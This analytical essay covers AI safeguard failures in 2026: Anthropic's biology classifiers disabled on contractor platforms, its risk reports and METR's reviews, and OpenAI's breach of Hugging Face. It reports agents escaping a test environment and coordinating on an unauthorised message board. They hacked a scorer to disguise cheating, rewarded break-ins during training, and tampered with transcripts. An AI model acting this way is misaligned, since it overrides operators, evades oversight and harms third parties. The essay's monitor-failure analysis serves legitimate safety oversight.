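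Drawing a more precise line is hard because good and bad projects can involve the same work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can't easily identify a scientist's purpose from a request for the toxic component alone.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a retrained classifier, with a rewritten constitution that describes harmless uses in more detail. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with more clinical tasks.

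Professional researchers gained much less. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Its separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to other Claude models, including Mythos, with more permissive safeguards. Vetting seems to suit these researchers better than further tuning, because knowing who is asking can help establish that a request is legitimate when its wording can't. But the protection then depends on how well someone checks identities, and Anthropic would soon disclose that it had left such checks to others.

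### Eleven months with the classifiers off

A week later, on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers had not been running on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and judge its answers to help train later models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced ASL-3, until April 2026, and that the roughly 50,000 people with access produced about 133 million exchanges.

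Most of these workers could hold open-ended conversations with Claude. Outside vendors had hired and vetted them, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic wrote that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

The cause was a flag, a setting attached to each request, that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent dangerous conversations to reviewers, presumably because somebody had reasoned that the company's own staff needed neither. But the flag was also set on contractors' traffic. If only the blocking had failed, reviewers might have noticed dangerous answers that the classifiers should have stopped. With the logging off too, the platforms produced no warnings, whether or not anyone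 was misusing them.

A few contractors also obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, it gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocks on biological misuse. An outsider told Anthropic about this in April 2026, and the company cut off their access within 90 minutes.

### Searching 133 million exchanges

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed during the period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million exchanges.

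| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Contractors' deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations could have had either a good or a bad purpose. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably didn't increase real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That fits the company's view that a novice would need weeks of help.

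The conclusion is probably right, but the search is weaker in one place than the totals suggest. Anthropic had said that an attacker could have found work as a red-teamer. Because red-teamers are paid to ask dangerous questions, the attacker's transcripts would have looked like everyone else's, and they would have been in the group where staff read only 30 of 378. A clean random sample of 30 can't rule out a few dozen bad transcripts among the rest. If there were 34, the sample would still have about a 5% chance of missing them all. Anthropic had just searched 133 million exchanges, so reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a modest addition. It would also help to know how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 misses.

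### Why the February rating changed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its summary of the protections for the company's strongest models listed real-time classifiers first. In August, Anthropic wrote that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and raised the rating for that period to low.

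The correction didn't depend on finding an attacker, because a risk rating describes what could have happened given the protections in place, and one of the main protections had been missing for tens of thousands of people. Anthropic also said the discovery made it think other similar problems were more likely. Mowshowitz thought this was the right worry, and was troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect.

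The gap looks worse by Anthropic's own standard from 2025. In a footnote to its safeguards report, Anthropic said that if the classifiers went down and Claude answered harmful questions, it would treat this as somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak was available, only worse. It expected such periods to be rare. It was prepared to tolerate a public jailbreak on one day in five or ten. The contractors had unblocked access every day for eleven months, although they were a much smaller group than the public.

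### Listing every route to a model

Anthropic had promised something close to the remedy at the start, in May 2025. It said it would keep an inventory of its deployed models "across different surfaces", check that the safeguards were still available on each, and test whether they worked consistently across its products. Nobody applied the promise to the platform for contractors, perhaps because it isn't a product.

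A better inventory starts from the model and covers everyone who can send it a request, including employees, contractors, outside testers and partner companies. Suppose people can reach Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section, by eight equally busy routes. Its classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests on seven of them and doesn't run on the eighth. The average block rate is almost 87% (7 × 99 ÷ 8), but it is zero for anyone who finds the eighth route. Improving the classifier wouldn't stop that person. This is why Mowshowitz says that if someone claimed to have got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover.

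The inventory also has to record what actually happens on each route, because a hidden flag can turn off a route's protection. Heron's developer could regularly send each route a harmless test request that the classifier should block, then check that it was blocked and that a record reached the reviewers. Separate switches for blocking and logging would let the developer exempt a trusted team from blocking while still logging its activity.

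One company's failure is weak evidence for an industry-wide rule, but these checks take little effort compared with building the classifiers, and other developers can run them to find out whether they have the same problem. Anthropic said it published the failure partly to encourage that. The Next Web noted in its August coverage of the disclosure that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

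## Risk reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological safeguards in a risk report, a kind of document it began publishing under its new policy in February 2026. The fault lay in how the company ran a platform, not in any one model, so a system card wouldn't have been a natural place to disclose it.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and uses it mostly to report what that model can do. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The risk report covers the whole company, including models that only staff use, and gives Anthropic's judgment on whether the benefits of carrying on justify the remaining risk.

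The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model is slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz had doubted that risk reports would be worth much, but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed some alarming things it could have kept to itself.

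### From draft to publication

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company prepares a risk report. Staff who know each danger well assess it and write the draft. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the reasoning and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see this criticism before they approve the report. Afterwards they pass the internal criticism on to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so directors learn of staff objections that they wouldn't see in the finished report.

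Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the policy might later impose. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a review of the misalignment section by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests without making them safer. A model is not an independent judge of the case for its own safety, but people can still check the specific criticisms it makes.

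Before publication, Anthropic can redact text to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or protect someone's privacy. It promises to mark each redaction and to try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and all staff with ordinary clearance get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to remove an alarming passage without many employees noticing.

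### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Anthropic requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, and the public version is heavily redacted. The redactions must be so extensive that an outside safety researcher couldn't tell from that version whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The trust can request a review in other cases. It didn't for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

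Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it has a large say in whether anyone has to review its work. So far it has done more than the rule requires. METR reviewed two sections of the August report before Anthropic had concluded that any model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic now says it has met the threshold, so its plan calls for at least one outside party to review its risk reports, the next of which is due by mid-February 2027.

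The policy requires reviewers to have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and to know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it thinks it is in training. Reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. The reviewing organisation, the individuals doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer, and the trust must approve it.

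Outside reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic can give different sections to different reviewers, but at least one of them must see each section. It can withhold text from reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive.

Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Anthropic also asks them to say whether its redactions are reasonable, and whether any of their disagreements with the report depend on text the public can't see.

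Anthropic asks outside reviewers for comments within 30 days, which looks optimistic. METR published its reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out. By the later date, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### The August argument about misalignment

The longest argument in Anthropic's August report is that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The argument excludes honest mistakes and lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model could do deliberately poor safety research, plant flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or copy its own weights out of the company.

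Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. It has reason to think the "known" kind already exists. Unknown "pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, so tests should have a good chance of revealing it. Unknown "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in particular situations, which the tests might not include.

For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three things:

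risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

The last term is the part of the harm that monitoring and other safeguards fail to prevent. Adding the results for the eight pathways gives their total risk. Anthropic argues separately that other pathways and deliberately engineered misalignment add little risk.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
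|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Invented numbers for Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section, illustrate the sum. Its developer gives one kind of misalignment a probability of 0.01 and a harm of 1,000 units, and expects safeguards to prevent half the harm. The risk is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 5 units. A second kind is more likely, with a probability of 0.05, but its harm is only 200 units, and it is easier to catch, so the developer expects safeguards to prevent 80% of the harm. Its risk is 0.05 × 200 × 0.2 = 2 units, which brings the total to 7 units.

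If the first probability should have been 0.05, that risk rises to 25 units and the total to 27, almost four times the original estimate. The developer could easily make such an error, because a 1% chance is hard to tell from a 5% chance when the event has never happened.

The estimate can be even further off if several inputs are wrong for the same reason. Suppose Heron is better at hiding its behaviour than its developer believes. Clean test results are then weaker evidence, so the first probability should be 0.05. The monitors also miss more, so the unmitigated shares should be 0.9 and 0.6. The total becomes 45 + 6 = 51 units, more than seven times the original estimate.

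Anthropic's argument starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around the oversight it relies on. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Its evidence is that Claude does badly when it has to reason without writing its reasoning down, or disguise what it is doing. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those tests and deliberately do badly. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the argument's limitations.

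The claim about safeguards relies partly on Anthropic's reasoning that a model would usually have to try many times to do serious harm, and that monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one of 20 attempts. But if the model has found a method the monitor can't recognise, more attempts don't make detection more likely. Mowshowitz was sceptical partly because Claude had broken into real websites during Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic hadn't noticed until it went back to look (a later section covers this).

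He also doubted that the eight pathways were enough. A developer that prepares for eight listed dangers and shows that it has dealt with them hasn't learned much about dangers that aren't on the list.

Anthropic uses words for its ratings, which seems sensible given how little data anyone has for the inputs. A number would look like a measurement when it was actually several guesses multiplied together. Words also let the company allow for doubts about the whole argument. Its claims added up to a "very low" risk, but it chose "low", up from "very low but not negligible" in February, because it was less certain than before. However, outsiders can't tell how much worse "low" is than "very low", or check the multiplication.

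### Three METR reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since the 2025 pilot. The first two reviews covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a misaligned model takes on its own that help bring about a later catastrophe. The third covered the risk of AI automating research.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research section of the February risk report |
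| Access | Full text, internal review, test samples, written answers, interviews | Full text and other non-public material | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review |
| Agreement on the risk | Yes, low | Yes, very low but not negligible | Yes, very low |
| Main objection | The model might reason about bad goals without writing this down | The alignment tests might miss misbehaviour | The evidence didn't support the conclusion |

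For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected to matter most. It also asked how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR can't publish the answers to the checklist.

Anthropic changed the report in response to that review. An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant. Some of those were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original issues. It also acted on a request to tell readers more about some redacted comparisons between models. The reviewers found the redactions small and fair.

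In March, METR mainly doubted the alignment tests. Claude Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR assessed both versions and told readers to rely on its review of the first. This is a good rule because the public should know what a company originally thought was good enough, even if the company deserves credit for fixing its report after seeing the criticism.

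The May review was the harshest. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from automating research, partly based on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic again planned a revision, and METR reviewed the expected changes separately.

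METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that came after the model's release. METR's own tests showed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR also relied on such evidence in March, when it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Using this evidence is a reasonable way to check a report that comes out after a release, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to release a model, and it hardly helps with one like Model 2, which the public never gets to use.

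METR had less information when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions.

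### Four companies in one study

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI instead of reviewing what a company had written. It looked at the risk that AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would run on their own without any person's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential details could be published, and then wrote the public report.

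METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity: what harmful things the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but didn't have the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

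The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could have left without the public finding out. Readers therefore can't know whether the four companies known to have stayed were the only ones that started.

METR openly described the compromises it had made to make this much progress. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies on capability or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main question. METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need the evaluation.

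### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's closest look at any of these companies began two days before the August report came out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

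METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Progress on that index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

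Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Earlier measurements may have underestimated Anthropic's models, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

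Anthropic's threshold requires progress to double, and METR's interval extends well to either side of 2, so the index doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

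METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its broadest conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

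Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair. A detailed account of how AI accelerates research could help rivals do the same, which would add to the danger METR was there to assess. But redacting those details also protects Anthropic's lead, so the safety and commercial arguments are hard to separate. In the 2025 pilot, METR could tell the public that the redactions were small. With much deeper access, METR knew far more, but outsiders could check a smaller share of its reasoning.

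Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Researchers can't develop good standards if they see only the reviewers' verdicts. Mowshowitz passed on a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let someone Anthropic hadn't chosen see the evidence.

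### Who can afford to annoy Anthropic?

Money is probably not METR's main problem. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. In its list of updates, METR reports raising about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026, so it could stay in business if Anthropic stopped working with it.

Access is harder to replace than funding because no donor can buy it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and describes giving a METR team access like an employee's. A reviewer that loses such access can still test public models, but it can't see Model 2 or the data that mattered most in the autumn. METR also helped Anthropic develop its first framework in 2023. The independence rules cover money and personal relationships, but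 not that kind of shared commitment to an approach.

The public record suggests that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic anyway. It said in May that a conclusion lacked adequate support, and in November that a threshold had plausibly been crossed before the company said so. Both findings were embarrassing, and Anthropic gave METR more access after the first. But METR has agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of catastrophic risk in each review where its verdict is described here. The risk may really have been low each time, but an outsider can't rule out that a reviewer with less to lose would have been harsher, especially as METR admits it left some unflattering claims out of its four-company study.

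Giving reviewers close access can reveal problems that a purely independent reader would miss. Someone reviewing only the February report could hardly have found the gap in the biological safeguards, because the people who wrote it had overlooked the platform too. In August, just gathering transcripts for METR led Anthropic to a set of records that its own search had missed, and then to another break-in by Claude.

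Using more reviewers would reduce the dependence on any one relationship. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It would be even easier to keep companies from leaving a study unnoticed. METR could announce the participating companies before the study started, so that any company that left would have to explain why.

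## OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and its post-mortem

METR examined how Anthropic judged its risks, and it also investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI published its technical post-mortem on 26 August, and most of what is known about decisions inside the company comes from it. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

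An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, played a smaller part. OpenAI had switched off some of both models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. Many copies of the models worked as agents at the same time, using software tools to pursue separate tasks.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone. In May, some of them began using a shared software service as a message board to leave notes for one another.

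| Date | Who knew what | What they could do | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Unclear, because OpenAI hasn't said whether the team could stop a run | When to report such a sighting to the people who handle security incidents |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff could advise stopping the test, but advised that it could continue | What staff must establish before a test continues |
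| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken over the shared service | They could take it offline and revoke the agents' access, and did | What must be true, and who must agree, before tests restart |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement | Hugging Face could protect its own systems. OpenAI could search its records | When a developer must check whether an unexplained agent is its own |
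| 19–21 July | OpenAI's responders saw unusual activity in the company's systems, then linked it to Hugging Face | They could stop the tests and warn Hugging Face | How soon to stop a test after an alert |

The decision on 27 June to continue the test is the easiest to criticise, though the staff had some excuse. A hacking test is bound to produce suspicious activity, and a team that stopped at every alert would never finish one. But these agents were exploring OpenAI's research network, and the responders knew the agents were using a message board, yet the test could go on without anyone having to show that this was harmless.

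One team saw the board in May and other staff found it in June. When the shared service failed on 4 July, the leaders of the response still didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI hasn't explained why the news didn't reach them.

The responders rebuilt the service, blocked the agents' known way in and told the software's maker. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had repaired a flaw but had not found out why its agents kept attacking the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access early the next day.

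OpenAI's two accounts of these missed chances differ slightly. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". "Should have" better describes 27 June, when responders had already traced the activity to its source.

### Hugging Face finds the intruder

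The agents broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. It also said it had removed the attacker, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. It instead used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders, though access before the attack would have been more useful.

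On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face had just described a swarm of agents that seemed to be running on a security research tool, and 12 days earlier OpenAI had found its own agents taking over an internal service. The connection was less obvious then than it is now, because many others could have launched such an attack, but OpenAI could have searched its own records as a precaution with little effort.

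OpenAI found the connection only after its agents attacked the company itself. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents began reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Later that afternoon they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

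On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role the next day.

In that statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the activity in OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion on its side several days earlier. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, was franker at the Black Hat security conference in August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. He said staff hadn't realised the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

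### Monitors that weren't running

OpenAI hadn't given the test direct internet access, but the agents could reach a shared service that had it. OpenAI concluded that it needed several independent controls for each security goal, so that breaking one wouldn't help an agent break the next. It now requires risky code to run in separate virtual machines behind two layers of network restrictions. It is also building tools that use its own models to keep testing these defences.

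OpenAI also had no quick way to stop everything. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and two days later it stopped all remaining training and use of that model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI is now developing software that can find and halt every run of a particular kind. An inventory of every place a model runs would have helped here, and might also have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards.

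OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. The monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not these hacking tests. That was unfortunate, because the agents in the tests often wrote down exactly what they were doing.

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off safeguards that refuse or block requests, since these would have hidden how well the models could hack. But a monitor that only alerts a person doesn't lower a test score. Anthropic had made a similar mistake when one flag turned off both the blocking and the logging on its contractors' platform.

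OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But replaying the same incident is an easy test, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. It is harder to tell how well the monitors would catch a different kind of attack.

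### Rewards for breaking the rules

OpenAI also examined how the models had learned to behave this way. It found cases in reinforcement learning where a model was rewarded for completing a task by exploiting its environment. Such rewards can make the behaviour more common.

In one, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got full credit. In another, an agent had to make a post with a particular timestamp, but the tools it was given could not set one. The agent gave itself control of the machine and changed the time.

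This kind of probing became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the main model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the messaging grew out of legitimate training in which agents work together.

This explanation is plausible, but a rise during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused the breach. OpenAI says they "may have contributed". A monitor also has to distinguish break-ins from the clever shortcuts that developers want a model to find, and that boundary is hard to draw.

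Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse by giving agents a reason to cheat. The hacking test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700)). Agents with larger reasoning budgets, which gave them more time to cheat, were also more likely to join the board.

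OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust instructions from other agents. In July, one agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, and the first took this as authorisation.

These changes address the causes OpenAI identified, and a model that can flag a broken task should be more useful to customers too. OpenAI could also remove much of the pressure by taking impossible tasks out of its tests, or by limiting how long agents can spend on them. It would lose some information that way, since it can't always tell an impossible task from a very hard one.

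### A rule for when to stop

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI was also responding to its finding that Astra might be Critical, so it is hard to say how much of the work on safeguards the breach alone would have prompted.

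The new monitoring applies to training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Simple detectors check everything the model generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

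Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers (running a model rather than updating it). The figure varies a lot between workloads and is not 20% of OpenAI's total spending on computing. The extra compute is still substantial, and a company under pressure to move faster might be tempted to cut back on monitoring.

On 27 June, responders established that the alert was real, so the new pause rule would have required them to pause if the alert had counted as one of the most serious. On 19 July, the rule would have required staff to pause the test by 12:33, more than two hours before agents started reading OpenAI's secrets.

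The most important change is therefore that staff now need a reason to let a test continue. In June, the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. Anthropic made a similar change in 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold.

The rule still depends on how OpenAI classifies an alert and whether staff comply. OpenAI was building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responded, but in August it still relied on people to do this. It also promised to decide who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Control over restarts mattered just as much in July, when tests resumed within two days of the discovery that agents had taken over the shared service.

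### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to study what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board during the July incident, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some refused because they thought the attack was unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack took part.

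Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate to a check that the scorer didn't actually run. This finding corrected OpenAI's first public account, given in July, that the models broke in to get the test's solutions.

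This difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers would help against a model that tries to steal them, but these agents already had the answers. They were trying to defeat the system that judged their work, which is a more serious problem for a company that relies on automated oversight.

The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents altered records of their actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied, though these were obvious tests rather than attempts to hide something important. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI should show that the records are different, because its new monitors check agents' actions as well as their reasoning.

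The investigators had good access for a short project. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and read raw model reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

But they had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found no case of it misleading them, but couldn't rule that out. They did catch it making mistakes and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

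A larger limitation is that the investigators didn't examine several questions that OpenAI left out of the assignment: how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, how OpenAI handled its investigation and whether its planned fixes were adequate. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. What is known about the decisions in May, June and early July, where the process failed, therefore comes from OpenAI's own account.

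OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they noted. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their effort not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident affected some judgement calls in the writing, though not their main conclusions. They faced a real trade-off, but its effect on the writing is another reason for someone OpenAI didn't choose to examine how staff handled the warnings.

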